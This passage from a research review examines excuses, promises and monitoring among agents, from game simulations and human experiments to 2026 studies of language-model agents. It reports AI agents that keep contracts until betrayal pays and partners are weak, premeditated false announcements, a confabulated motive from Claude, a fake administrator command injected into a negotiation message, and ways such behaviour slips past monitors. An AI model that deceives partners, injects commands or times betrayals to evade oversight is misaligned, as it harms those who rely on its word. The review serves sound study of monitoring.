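How often agents revise their models of each other also matters. In preliminary runs at an error rate of 10%, pairs that revised every 50 rounds averaged 2.76 points per round, while pairs that revised every five rounds averaged 1.93. Frequent revision makes an agent overreact to a run of bad luck, and its partner then has to respond to that overreaction.

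The agent had no such collapse against tit-for-tat, which has no beliefs to upset. It did better than a comparison agent that treated every move as intentional, though the difference disappeared at an error rate of 25%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because only the first agent knew the error rate. With any noise at all, both agents learned to exploit Pavlov, a strategy that switches moves after a bad payoff, so an agent that understands others' intentions can also use that understanding to cheat them.

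"Intention" here means only the move that the other player was trying to make. The five methods would therefore report quite different things about B's overstay:

| Method | What it detects | What it might report at the bay |
|---|---|---|
| Kaminka and Tambe | A failure of coordination | Both robots are acting as if the bay were theirs |
| Pereira and colleagues | Signs of an abandoned goal | B's actions are not bringing it closer to leaving |
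| Banerjee and colleagues | The likely time of a departure | B probably left its plan at 10:00 |
| Wilkins and colleagues | A departure worth someone's attention | B is more than 30 seconds late |
| Mahadew and Shock | Whether a move was intended | B probably meant to stay |

Only Mahadew and Shock's agent is built to distinguish a jammed latch from a deliberate overstay. It would treat a robot that overstayed to charge its battery for a hospital order the same as one that overstayed just to get a fuller battery. A needs to know B's reason to tell those two cases apart.

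### Agents that explain themselves

*Socially Intelligent Genetic Agents for the Emergence of Explicit Norms* (Agrawal, Ajmeri and Singh, 2022) simulates agents that give reasons. Each agent decides whether to let its owner's phone ring. It follows norms, which are rules of behaviour that members of a group expect each other to follow, and these can conflict. If Alice gets an urgent call during a meeting, her agent should let the phone ring under the norm of answering urgent calls, but keep it silent under the norm of ignoring calls in meetings. The people around her may then sanction her, for example by scowling.

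In one version of the simulation, when Alice's agent breaks a norm by letting her phone ring, it also sends the norms that led it to do so. If a neighbour follows some of those norms, the neighbour's agent adds the norms it received to its own assessment of the situation. If it would then have let the phone ring too, it doesn't sanction Alice. Otherwise it rejects the explanation and sanctions her, and Alice's agent learns from the sanction. This test is close to asking whether the affected parties would accept the change if they knew the facts.

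Agrawal and colleagues compared these agents with others that learned norms without giving explanations, and with a third group that followed fixed rules. They ran each simulation eight times for 10,000 steps. They measured cohesion, the share of an agent's actions that those affected saw as complying with the norms, in four kinds of society:

| What agents care about | Fixed rules | Learning without explanations | Learning with explanations |
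|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | 27% | 56% | 89% |
| Only themselves | 27% | 49% | 68% |
| Only others | 27% | 70% | 77% |
| A mixture of these | 27% | 58% | 78% |

Explanations also improved the agents' average payoffs in every society. Part of this improvement comes from how the researchers set the payoffs. When a phone rings in a library, a neighbour loses 1 point if there is no explanation but gains 1 point if it accepts an explanation. Real library users might understand why a phone rang and still be annoyed.

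Among agents that cared about everyone equally, those without explanations learned to let the phone ring for urgent calls, for calls from people they knew, and at home or in an emergency room. Those with explanations learned to let it ring for any caller in any place, because their neighbours had come to accept so many exceptions that little was left of the rule. Among selfish agents, the same norms emerged with and without explanations, but cohesion still rose from 49% to 68% with explanations because neighbours excused behaviour they would have chosen themselves.

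An agent in this simulation can't lie, because its explanation consists of the norms its software actually used. The problem in the excuse game, where honest and dishonest robots send the same message, therefore doesn't arise. The results show what explanations can achieve when A can know they are true.

An explanation may not need to reveal everything. In Ajmeri and others' 2018 system, agents that broke a norm disclosed the whole situation, including where they were and who was calling. Agrawal and colleagues compared that system with their own after 3,000 steps and found almost the same cohesion, about 74%, although their agents disclosed about a fifth less. B might likewise be able to tell A that it had an urgent medical order without naming the patient.

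### Sanctions in Diplomacy

*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) uses the board game Diplomacy, in which agents do have reasons to deceive each other. Seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. They negotiate before each turn, then all reveal their moves at once. A unit can usually advance against resistance only with another unit's support, so players need allies, but the rules don't oblige them to keep their agreements.

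The researchers started with programs that already played well without communicating, and gave them two ways to make contracts for the next turn. In the first, two players make peace if both propose it, and neither may then move into the other's territory or help anyone else do so. In the second, each player can propose to any other player a complete set of moves for both of them. Every player then picks one of the proposals that involve it, and two players have a contract only if they pick the same one. The programs decide what to propose and accept by simulating how the turn might go under different contracts and looking for deals that benefit both sides.

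Programs that could negotiate and always kept their agreements won up to 2.5 times as often as programs that couldn't negotiate. With peace contracts alone, the advantage was at most 56%. Kramár and colleagues then introduced programs that broke their contracts. The simplest played as if they had never agreed to anything. A more sophisticated kind assumed that its partner would keep the agreement and chose its own best move on that assumption. It won two to three times as often as the programs that kept their agreements.

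They tested two defences. One kind of defender stopped negotiating with any player that had broken a contract with it, for the rest of the game. This greatly reduced the cheats' advantage, but they could still keep some of it when there were few defenders. The other kind also kept its own promises, but it tried to harm a player that had broken one by maximising its own chance of winning minus the cheat's. When such defenders were in the majority, a cheat won much less often than they did.

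Some cheats can wait for a better moment, however. The researchers designed one that kept its word until breaking it promised a large enough gain and its victims were too weak to retaliate. They tuned it over many thousands of games against six of the harsher defenders. The version that won most often honoured 99.8% of its peace contracts and 99.7% of the more detailed ones. It won only 1% to 2% more often than the defenders, so the sanctions had removed nearly all the profit from cheating. In the few games where it broke an agreement, it did so late, around turn 82 of 101 with peace contracts, and won more than half of them. (Seven equal players would each win about one game in seven, but this one only struck when it was already in a strong position.)

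A player with a 99.8% record looks to a monitor more reliable than almost any honest partner at a depot with sticky latches, yet it would betray its partners when they could least defend themselves. Past behaviour is a poor guide to what an agent will do when the stakes are much higher than before, so A should also consider what B stands to gain this time.

Defenders also give up some of their own chance of winning when they punish another agent. Kramár and colleagues found that a group of defenders was nearly stable, but a defender might do slightly better by no longer punishing. If enough of them stopped, cheating would become advantageous again. They suggest that repeated games against the same opponents, or a reputation system, could help.

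Neither kind of defender could recognise a justified departure, because both react to any move outside the contract, whatever the reason for it. This does little harm in this game. A contract covers only the next turn, and the board doesn't change between the agreement and the move, so no new reason to depart can arise, like the hospital calling at 9:58. The programs' orders also never go astray, so there are no accidental breaches like those caused by a jammed latch. The defenders can therefore punish every breach without punishing the innocent, and the measured benefit of sanctions doesn't reflect any harm from false alarms.

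That loss could be large, as it is for unforgiving players in a noisy prisoner's dilemma. If one contract in a hundred failed by accident, two honest players with a contract on each of 80 turns would have only a 45% chance of still negotiating with each other at the end. Defenders at the charging bay would need some way to forgive, or to check B's reasons. Agrawal and colleagues' agents consider reasons, but none of the agents they deal with lie. Kramár and colleagues' programs often deal with cheats and have no way to receive an explanation.

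### Diplomacy with language models

Kramár and colleagues' contracts are precise enough for a program to check. Language models can play Diplomacy in ordinary English, which makes it harder to tell what a player has promised and easier for the player to make excuses. The first notable program of this kind was Meta's Cicero, presented in 2022, which combined a language model with a separate planning system and played at human level.

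*Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses Cicero to look for deception before any deviation has happened. When a player proposes a joint plan, the method compares the suggested moves with those Cicero predicts and treats a mismatch as a possible sign of deceit. At the bay, this would mean checking whether leaving at 10:00 makes sense for B before relying on its message. The evidence is limited by the available labels. One set of games with annotated lies is small, and a much larger collection of 40,000 games and 13 million messages has no thorough labels. For the larger collection, people checked the messages that the method flagged, which shows how many flags are right but not how many lies the method missed.

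Cicero needed special training on human games. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to describe the board in text that lets general-purpose language models play without such training. The models make promises, scheme and betray each other without having been trained to. In a closer study of four models, each behaved in a characteristic way against similar opponents, but some changed their strategies dramatically against stronger ones. A model's record with one set of partners may therefore be a poor predictor of how it will treat another.

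They also tested what makes a language model less hostile to an enemy. In a game where all six other powers regarded Turkey as an enemy, they told the model playing Turkey to win the others over by one particular method. Mistral-Small, a small model, played all six other powers. Over twenty trials of each method, lies and sincere apologies worked much better than reasoned argument or appeals to fairness and empathy, which had hardly any effect. A fake administrator's command inserted into the message worked about as often as the best honest or dishonest method, and shifted the other powers' attitudes more than twice as far.

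Mistral-Small would have been poor at judging excuses. A newer or larger model might do better, since Duffy and colleagues tested only this one as the listener. But before a depot used a language model to assess B's explanations, it would need to find out whether the model responded to evidence or just to a well-written apology.

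## Laboratory experiments with people

In an experiment, a computer records each player's choice before chance can change it, so the researchers know whether a defection was an accident and whether the player's excuse was true. They can also see how the other player responded. At the charging bay, A never has all of this information.

Three experiments have used almost the same noisy prisoner's dilemma. Two strangers at separate computers can each pay 2 points to give the other a larger sum, the computer reverses one choice in eight, and the game continues after each round with probability 7/8. When it ends, the players get new partners. Players know these odds, and their screens call the choices A and B, not "cooperate" and "defect". The experiments differ in what a player learns about the other's intention: nothing, the truth, or the other player's claim.

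### Hidden intentions

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) tested 384 people at Harvard who could see the move their partner ended up making but not the one their partner had intended. When cooperating meant giving up 2 points so that the partner gained 3, always defecting was the only equilibrium, and people cooperated in 32% of rounds. When the partner gained 4, 5 or 8 points instead, cooperation could be an equilibrium, and people cooperated in 49% to 61% of rounds.

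In the games with higher returns, players still cooperated 63% to 77% of the time after a partner's first defection, compared with 13% to 42% in similar games without errors. In a survey afterwards, many wrote that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt once and would have started defecting after a second or third defection. Others had exploited this leniency by cooperating in the first round and then defecting repeatedly, hoping that their partner would blame the computer.

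A moderate error rate did little harm to cooperation. When players could give up 2 points to give their partner 8, they cooperated in 78% of rounds if there were no errors, 82% if one move in sixteen was an error, and 59% if one in eight was.

### Intentions shown truthfully

Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, then told players both what their partner had chosen and what the computer had carried out. At the charging bay, this would be like giving A a fault log that B could not alter. When a player could give up 2 points to give their partner 3, cooperation rose from 32% to 60%. When the partner received 8 instead, it rose from 59% to 75%. Both rates were about as high as in games without errors.

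When chance made the outcome differ from a partner's intention, 82% of the players' next choices matched the intention. Players also needed simpler strategies when they could see intentions. The share of cooperative strategies that depended on nothing earlier than the previous round rose from 43% with intentions hidden to between 74% and 81% with intentions visible. Seeing intentions also made players somewhat less lenient when cooperating meant giving up 2 points to give the partner 8, presumably because they no longer had to allow for bad luck.

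Some people still took outcomes into account. In the game with low returns, about 15% used a strategy that punished repeated accidental defections as well as deliberate ones. In the game with high returns, about 19% forgave a partner who had tried to defect but cooperated by accident.

People pay less attention to each other's intentions when they will not meet again. In a one-round experiment by Gary Charness and David Levine, which Rand and colleagues cite, 59% of people rewarded a partner whose good intention had turned out well, but only 28% did when the same intention had turned out badly. An owner who deals with B only once might therefore be harsher about a jammed latch than one who shares the bay with B every day.

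How an accident is described also affects how intentional it seems. In a follow-up study, 96 people rated how intentional a bad outcome was on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 2.3 when the instructions described the accident as an error that changed the person's move, and 3.3 when they described the same odds as a lottery the person had chosen. "B's latch failed" may likewise sound more innocent than "B took a one-in-eight risk of leaving late", even if the facts are identical.

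### Intentions merely claimed

A monitor usually has only the other agent's word for what it meant to do. Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017) tested 312 people at the University of Nottingham in *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, the published version of the noisy-game study discussed earlier. About half had to send "I chose A" or "I chose B" along with each choice. The computer might reverse the choice, but it always delivered the message as sent. The partner saw the message and the outcome together, after making their own choice for that round.

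Senders wrote their message before they knew whether the computer would accidentally reverse their move. An honest cooperator sent the same message every round, and it worked as an excuse only when the computer reversed the move. Players never found out what their partner had really chosen, so they couldn't catch a partner in a particular lie.

The table combines the three experiments:

| Where | What players learned about intentions | Cooperation when 2 points bought 3 | Cooperation with higher returns |
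|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | Nothing | 32% | 59% (2 bought 8) |
| Harvard | The truth | 60% | 75% (2 bought 8) |
| Nottingham | Nothing | 25% | 33% (2 bought 4) |
| Nottingham | The other player's claim | 21% | 44% (2 bought 4) |

Messages raised cooperation from 33% to 44% when returns were high. When returns were low, cooperation fell from 25% to 21% with messages, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison between the two laboratories is fairest in the low-return game, where both used the same payoffs. In that game, showing people the truth raised cooperation by 28 percentage points, while letting them make claims did not raise it.

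Differences between conditions within each laboratory are more reliable than the cooperation rates themselves. In the game where a player could give up 2 points to give the other player 4, people cooperated in 49% of rounds at Harvard and 33% at Nottingham when they could not send messages. This gap of 16 percentage points is larger than the effect of the messages. Arechar and colleagues suspect that it comes from differences in the participants or the lengths of the games. The Harvard result seems sound, since FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, which succeeded. But if two universities can differ this much, their cooperation rates are a poor guide to how often companies sharing a charging bay will cooperate.

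### What an excuse was worth

A player who saw a defection together with a claim to have cooperated had to guess whether the claim was true. It was true in 24% of cases when returns were high, but in only 8% when they were low. In both games, about 40% of those who chose to defect claimed to have cooperated, and the rest admitted defecting. The claim was more often true when returns were high because more people cooperated in the first place.

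The published percentages make it possible to reconstruct roughly what happened in every 1,000 choices:

| | High returns | Low returns |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to cooperate and said so | 440 | 200 |
| Of these, reversed into a defection | 55 | 25 |
| Chose to defect but claimed to have cooperated | 220 | 320 |
| Of these, came out as a defection | 193 | 280 |
| Share of excused defections that were accidents | 22% | 8% |

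Rounding and luck in how the errors fell probably explain the small difference between 22% and the observed 24%.

The same figures show how informative the message was. Almost nobody who chose to cooperate said otherwise, so players who defected by accident almost always claimed to have cooperated. Players who defected on purpose made this claim about 40% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the claim therefore multiplied the odds of an accident by about 2.5 in both games. But accidents were a much less likely explanation to begin with when returns were low. Without the message, a player would have put the chance of an accident at about 3% in that game, compared with 10% in the game with high returns.

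In the excuse game described earlier, liars and honest robots all sent the same message, so A learned nothing from it. The Nottingham messages carried some information because most deliberate defectors didn't use the excuse available to them. Even so, about three in four excuses were false in the better of the two games, so a monitor that believed every excuse would usually have been wrong.

Players gave the messages only a little weight. When a partner's message and the outcome disagreed, a player's next choice matched the message 41% of the time with high returns and 29% with low returns. The 82% figure at Harvard was for intentions that players knew to be true.

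### How track record changed the response

How players responded to an excuse depended heavily on the partner's previous round. The table shows how often they cooperated after a defection, given what their partner had done in the last two rounds:

| Two rounds ago | Last round | High returns | Low returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated and claimed to have cooperated | Defected but claimed to have cooperated | 52% | 31% |
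| Defected but claimed to have cooperated | Defected but claimed to have cooperated | 16% | 7% |
| Cooperated and claimed to have cooperated | Defected and admitted it | 29% | 14% |

Players were right to react so strongly to a second mismatch. Suppose a partner is equally likely to be an honest cooperator or a cheat who chooses to defect every round and always claims to have cooperated. The honest partner's move comes out as cooperation with probability 7/8 and as defection with probability 1/8, and the cheat's probabilities are reversed. One cooperation followed by one defection is equally likely from either partner, so the odds stay even. Two defections in a row have a probability of 1/64 from the honest partner and 49/64 from the cheat, so the probability that the partner is honest falls to 1 in 50. Real players fall between these extremes, but it still makes sense to treat a second mismatch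 in a row very differently from the first.

At the charging bay, A could likewise accept B's first report of a jammed latch and ask for evidence after the second. A would need to be more careful if the latch could stay broken overnight, because a real fault can cause several late departures in a row, whereas the computer's errors were independent of each other.

Arechar and colleagues also estimated which strategies people were using. With high returns, they estimated that 30% of players used a strategy of punishing an admitted defection at once but waiting for a second mismatch before punishing an excused one. These estimates depend on which strategies the researchers consider. In the 2016 working paper, they estimated that 40% of players in the game with low returns and no messages always defected. The estimate was 63% in the published version, which used a longer list of candidate strategies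 and a different selection procedure. The main cooperation and forgiveness rates are the same in both versions.

### Admitting a deliberate defection

Admitting a defection did not benefit players in the next round. When returns were high, a player who defected after a cooperative round had a 52% chance of being forgiven if they gave an excuse, but only 29% if they admitted it. Excuses also carried no risk, because nobody could check them. If A could read B's fault log, a false excuse might hurt B more than an admission, but the experiment didn't test this.

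Many people admitted their defections anyway. The first time they defected in a game, 45% admitted it when returns were high and 49% when returns were low. Admissions became more common as a game went on, mainly when the partner had just defected and admitted it. Arechar and colleagues suggest that players may have wanted to make clear that they were punishing the partner, not trying to exploit them. Players may also have disliked lying, and they had less to gain from a lie once cooperation had broken down.

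They also describe an experiment by Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg in which employers tended to believe an unflattering admission. An employer had to decide whether to hire someone whose ability only that person knew. When one possible outcome benefited both sides, some people with low ability wrote that they had low ability but intended to treat the employer well. All fifteen of these statements were true, and employers tended to trust them. In the same part, six of the twenty-eight people with low ability claimed to have high ability, and seven sent nothing. B's operators might similarly be believed if they admitted that they are bad at estimating charging times and offered A a longer margin, because the admission doesn't make B look better.

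### When lying paid

In the Nottingham experiment, 92% of those who sent messages with high returns and 98% of those who sent them with low returns lied at least once. But more than half of the senders sent false messages no more than 30% of the time.

Whether lying was profitable depended on the returns. When returns were low, people who usually opened a game by defecting and claiming to have cooperated earned 0.43 points per round, while everyone else averaged 0.24. When returns were high, people who usually opened with honest cooperation earned 0.95, and everyone else averaged 0.85. But in the high-return game, players whose choices best fitted a strategy of always defecting and lying about it earned 0.99, compared with 0.80 for those who always defected and admitted it. Only about 6% of players used the lying strategy, so their earnings are a rough estimate. Still, honest cooperators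 may have been protected less by their ability to spot liars than by how few people were willing to lie all the time.

Players had little money to gain by lying. Thirty points were worth £1, so defecting instead of cooperating saved a player about 7 pence. Players received £14.42 on average, including £10 for turning up, and took an average of 1.8 seconds per choice. Other research cited by Arechar and colleagues found that people's honesty depended partly on how much they stood to gain by lying. If B's owner could earn hundreds of pounds a month from false reports of jammed latches, A should not expect B to admit 60% of its deliberate overstays.

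### Free conversation

Players had to send one of two messages, which left out most of what people do when they explain themselves. They could not apologise, give details, propose a rule for the future or stay silent. They also had nothing to report except what they had just chosen. The game included accidents and defections but no justified plan change like the hospital order, so these experiments leave open how readily people would excuse one.

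Richer messages can have larger effects. Arechar and colleagues cite a group experiment in which talking in a chat room raised contributions to a common fund almost as much as talking face to face, while exchanging numbers had no effect. In another study, in which two firms repeatedly set prices, free messages could harm cooperation, while messages that cost something to send improved it.

Dvorak and Fehrler (2018), in *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, let people talk in a noisy repeated prisoner's dilemma and varied what they could observe. Under perfect monitoring, players knew what their partner had chosen. Under public monitoring, both saw the same unreliable signal of the choice. Under private monitoring, each player had a separate signal, as A and B do when only A can read the bay sensor. Communication improved the players' joint results in all three cases.

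The timing of the conversation also affected cooperation. In the versions where both players saw the same signal, cooperation was 26% without communication, 79% with a chat before the first round and 90% with a chat before every round. Anwar and Georgalos calculated these rates from Dvorak and Fehrler's data in *Playing Against the Machine* (2026). They report that proposals to cooperate were the most important messages, and that later chats let people return to agreements they had left incomplete. When people could talk every round, between 94% and 100% of them used lenient and forgiving strategies, depending on what they could observe.

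The first chat alone therefore added 53 percentage points, compared with 11 for the messages at Nottingham. The payoffs and error rates differ, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the form of the messages. But the Nottingham players read each message only after both had moved, too late to coordinate that round, whereas Dvorak and Fehrler let people agree on a plan in advance. A and B may likewise gain more from discussing the timetable before they start sharing the bay than from explanations afterwards.

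### Talking to an AI partner

Anwar and Georgalos tested whether conversation works as well when one player is a language model. Between March and June 2026, they had 234 people in Lancaster and Birmingham play seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas each. The games had payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0, a four-in-five chance of another round, and no errors in carrying out players' moves. Some people knowingly played against GPT-5.2, and the others played against another participant.

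| Partner | Chat | Participants | How often participants cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 54 | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before the first round | 72 | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 54 | 85% |
| Another person | Before every round | 54 | 76% |

One conversation raised cooperation with the AI by 35 points, and further conversations added almost nothing. Anwar and Georgalos suggest this is because GPT-5.2 was predictable, which gave people little reason to renegotiate. It cooperated in the first round of at least 90% of games, whether or not anyone had talked to it.

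The difference between an AI and a human partner is less certain. It shrank from 8 points overall to 3 in the last three games, where it could easily have been due to chance. People also had 120 seconds per round to chat with the AI but only 40 with another person. Those who chatted with the AI played in Lancaster, while those who chatted with another person or played the AI without chat were in Birmingham. A difference between the cities could account for some of the 35 points, though probably not most of them.

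Without conversation, many people took advantage of the AI. Cooperation broke down in 64% of these games, and in nearly all of those breakdowns the person had defected first. This fits earlier research that Anwar and Georgalos cite, in which people expected an AI partner to be as cooperative as a human but cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it. GPT-5.2 usually retaliated, in more than half of cases until the game ended, and a person who wanted to restore cooperation had no way to say so.

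Very simple messages can also help people cooperate with machines. *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall and colleagues, 2018) describes S#, an algorithm that plays repeated games with people and sends them short signals. In more complex games, where a plan takes many moves to describe, it sends phrases such as "Let's cooperate" and lets the person work out the details. According to Anwar and Georgalos, pre-programmed messages of this kind roughly doubled mutual cooperation, bringing it to about the level found between two people.

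Anwar and Georgalos also compared what players wrote with what they did next. They report that participants kept 94% to 98% of their promises to cooperate but carried out only half of their threats to punish. These figures combine messages from people and from GPT-5.2, which wrote far more of them. In the chats before every round, about 560 messages contained a threat, and people wrote only about 14 of these. The researchers could check 108 threats against a partner's actual defection, so at least 94 of those came from GPT-5.2. Most of the promises in these figures also came from GPT-5.2. The finding is therefore mainly about how one model behaves and provides little evidence about whether people keep their word to a machine.

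People rarely used the chat to repair a relationship. They mentioned forgiveness or making amends in 4.7% of their messages to the AI when they could write only before the first round, and in 2.5% when they could write before every round. GPT-5.2 did so in about one in five of its messages. The game had no noise, so players had no accidents to explain, and there were also few breakdowns to repair with the AI.

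When two people played each other, though, 28% of rounds came after someone had defected, yet the researchers found no mention of forgiveness or repair in any of 932 messages. Half of those messages were one or two words long.

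## Experiments with language-model agents

Researchers can put a language model in the same situation thousands of times, change one detail, and read what the model wrote before it acted, which they cannot do with people. Four studies from 2026 used this method to examine how models treat announcements and promises.

| Study | What it tested | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, April | Whether models keep to an announcement assigned to them | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 in three sizes, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-v3.2, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B and 235B |
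| Shi and colleagues, July | Whether models plan in advance to break their own announcements | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick |
| Wei and colleagues, October | Whose word models accept when someone cancels a promise | GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.8 27B, Qwen3.5 9B, Gemma 4 12B, Llama 3.1 8B |
| Tang and colleagues, October | Whether models promise things they cannot do | GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemma 4 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B, Ministral 3 14B |

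OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since these studies, so the kinds of mistakes reported are more useful to a monitor than the exact percentages.

### Announcements that the models did not choose

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi and colleagues gave each model the rules of a game and told it to maximise its own outcome. The prompt then stated what the model and the other players had publicly announced, and the model chose its action in private. The other players existed only in the prompt. The researchers tested the possible combinations of announcements in six games, for groups of three to five players. On average, the models deviated from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios.

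The researchers sorted each deviation by comparing its results with what would have happened if the model had kept to its announcement, assuming all the others kept to theirs. The last column shows how often models made each type of deviation when it was available.

| Type | Effect on the model | Effect on the group | How often models made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Gains | Gains or is unaffected | 73% |
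| Selfish | Gains | Loses | 38% |
| Altruistic | Does not gain | Gains | 28% |
| Sabotaging | Does not gain | Does not gain | 19% |

In one of the games, three fishermen share a lake and each can catch up to five fish. If they catch more than nine between them, the lake collapses and they all get nothing. Suppose the model has announced that it will catch two, and each of the others has announced four. If everyone keeps their word, the total is ten and the lake collapses. If the model catches one fish instead, the lake survives and the model gets one fish and the others four each, so this deviation is win-win. If it catches none, the others still get four each but the model is no better off than if it had kept its word, so the deviation is altruistic. Catching three or more changes nothing, because the lake collapses anyway.

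If the others had announced only seven fish between them, the model's two would have been safe, and catching a third would have been a sabotaging deviation. In the five-player Diner's Dilemma, a diner who announces the cheap dish but orders the expensive one deviates selfishly, gaining 3.80 and costing each of the other four 1.20.

The other two fishermen would surely have agreed to let the model catch one fish instead of two, so that deviation is a justified plan change.

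However, the sorting depends on the assumption that everyone else keeps their word. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, everyone loses 5 if nobody volunteers, and a player who leaves the job to someone else gains 1. If all five players announce that they will volunteer and one backs out, that deviation counts as win-win. When Shi and colleagues later had groups of five Llama agents play this game, 98% of the agents broke their announcement in the first round, and nobody volunteered in any of the twenty groups.

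The 56.6% average deviation rate can be compared with that of a program that picks the best reply to the other players' announcements and ignores its own. The models faced each possible announcement of their own equally often, so this program would deviate half the time in the three games with two options and five times in six in the three games with six options, or 66.7% on average. GPT-5 mini deviated in exactly 66.7% of scenarios at every group size. The average for all nine models was only ten points lower, so most of them seem to have given their supposed announcements little weight. The clear exception was Qwen3 30B, which deviated in 29% of scenarios.

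It is doubtful that these were broken promises. Owens holds that a promisor must intend to take on an obligation, and these models never promised anything. The experimenters wrote the announcement, told the model to maximise its own outcome, and gave it no partner who could have relied on its word. Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same choices, and they expect a model that breaks an assigned announcement to break its own too.

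The two studies give mixed support for this. In a game called Weakest Link, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke half of its assigned announcements, while Claude Opus 4.6, choosing its own, kept all 1,000. In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5 broke half of its assigned announcements and GPT-5.2 broke 97% of its own. These are different models in different set-ups, but a model that chooses its announcements can also announce something it does not mean. The rate for assigned announcements could therefore overestimate or underestimate how often models break their own.

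The experiment does resemble one real situation, in which an agent takes over a task from another and finds in the log that its predecessor made a promise. Whoever received the promise will expect the new agent to keep it, but these results suggest that the agent may not do so just because the promise is in the log.

### What models wrote about breaking an announcement

The models also gave brief reasons for their choices. GPT-5.1 read the reasons for all 20,428 individual answers that departed from the announcement and scored how far each acknowledged the departure:

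| What the model wrote | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Did not mention its announcement | 50% |
| Mentioned it but not that it was departing from it | 4% |
| Acknowledged the change in neutral terms, such as "reconsidering" | 30% |
| Used words such as "lie" or "defect", or noted that nothing enforced the announcement | 5% |
| Reasoned strategically, for example that others might also deviate | 12% |

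Shi and colleagues conclude that for most models, promise-breaking occurs without "verbalized awareness". That holds only if neutral acknowledgements count as a lack of awareness. If they count as awareness, most promise-breaking answers lacked it in only four of the nine models. GPT-5 mini did not mention its announcement in 83% of these answers, compared with 19% for Qwen3 235B.

A model that doesn't mention its announcement may have overlooked it, or may have left it out of a short answer. Some developers also filter the model's reasoning before outsiders can read it. A monitor therefore can't treat the missing mention as evidence of an innocent mistake.

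A monitor also can't take every confession at face value. In one published example, experimenters wrote an announcement that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would catch no fish and attributed it to Claude. Claude then caught five, and explained that it had made the announcement to encourage the others to catch more. It was giving a motive for something it had never done. A monitor that asks an agent why it made an earlier statement could also get a fluent but made-up answer.

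### Planned deception and changes of mind

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi and colleagues let the agents write their own announcements. Groups of five played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan covering what it would do and what it would tell the others. The agents then made their announcements in turn, and finally each chose its action in private. Comparing the three records gives four patterns:

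| Announcement matches the plan | Action matches the announcement | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Honest |
| Yes | No | Changed its mind after announcing |
| No | No | Planned to deceive and did so |
| No | Yes | Planned to deceive but kept its word |

At the charging bay, A can only see whether B's action matches its announcement. If A could also read B's plan from 9:00, it could tell whether B already meant to stay when it sent the message or changed its mind at 9:58.

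In groups where all five agents were the same model, about 79% of broken announcements were premeditated, meaning that the agent's private plan had already differed from what it announced. The rate depended heavily on the model and the game:

| Game | Model | Announcements broken | Share of these planned in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | GPT-5.2 | 97% | Over 99% |
| Diner's Dilemma | Llama 4 Maverick | 98% | Over 99% |
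| El Farol Bar | Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | Practically all |
| El Farol Bar | GPT-5.2 | 49% | 32% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% | 44% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | GPT-5.2 | 29% | 4.5% |

(In El Farol Bar, going out is enjoyable only if fewer than half of the players go.)

In the Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 usually announced what it had planned and changed course only after seeing the other announcements. It broke 10% of its announcements in the first round and about a third from the fourth round on, which the researchers interpret as learning to leave volunteering to others. The average payoffs imply that nobody volunteered in at least one round in seven. A monitor that excused every unplanned deviation would miss this kind of free-riding.

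Conversely, an agent can plan a false announcement without meaning harm. The Llama agents that announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one had nearly always planned to do so, so the study classifies their generosity as premeditated deception. These agents also gave partners who cooperated in nearly every round an average trust rating of 1.07 out of 5.

When one GPT-5.2 agent played with four Claude agents, however, almost everyone ordered the expensive dish throughout. Even so, the Claude agents' average trust in GPT-5.2 rose from 2.8 in the first five rounds to 4.1 in the last five. The rating scale partly explains this. A 5 meant that a player "reliably follows through", so an agent could earn it by announcing that it would be selfish and then acting selfishly.

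The Public Goods game shows the same problem over time. Each player has five tokens and can put any number of them into a pool, which grows by half and is then shared equally. Players earn 5 each if nobody contributes and 7.50 each if everyone contributes everything.

| | Announcements broken in round 1 | Announcements broken in round 10 | Average payoff in round 1 | Average payoff in round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
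| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 5% | 5.12 | 5.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 8% | 5.00 | 6.07 |

The agents from both models almost stopped breaking their announcements. By the last round, though, the Claude agents were contributing about two tokens each, while the GPT-5.2 agents were contributing practically none and saying so in advance. A monitor that checked only whether agents did what they announced would have seen the same improvement in both.

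A written plan is also imperfect evidence of intent. Shi and colleagues point out that a model generates its plan like any other text, and that the plan may not reflect the process behind the decision. The set-up may also have raised the premeditation rate. The prompt had separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would say, which could suggest that the two might differ. The agent then saw its plan again before the announcement and before the final choice, which would encourage it to carry the plan out. The agents were told that no other player would see their plans, and an agent that expected a monitor to read its plan might write something different.

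### When models read announcements differently

The researchers also formed mixed groups. In the Diner's Dilemma, a single Llama agent did badly among four agents of another model:

| Other four agents | When Llama announced | Llama's average payoff | Others' average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | First | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| GPT-5.2 | Last | 0.23 | 2.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | First | 0.02 | 2.62 |
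| Claude Opus 4.6 | Last | −0.10 | 2.67 |

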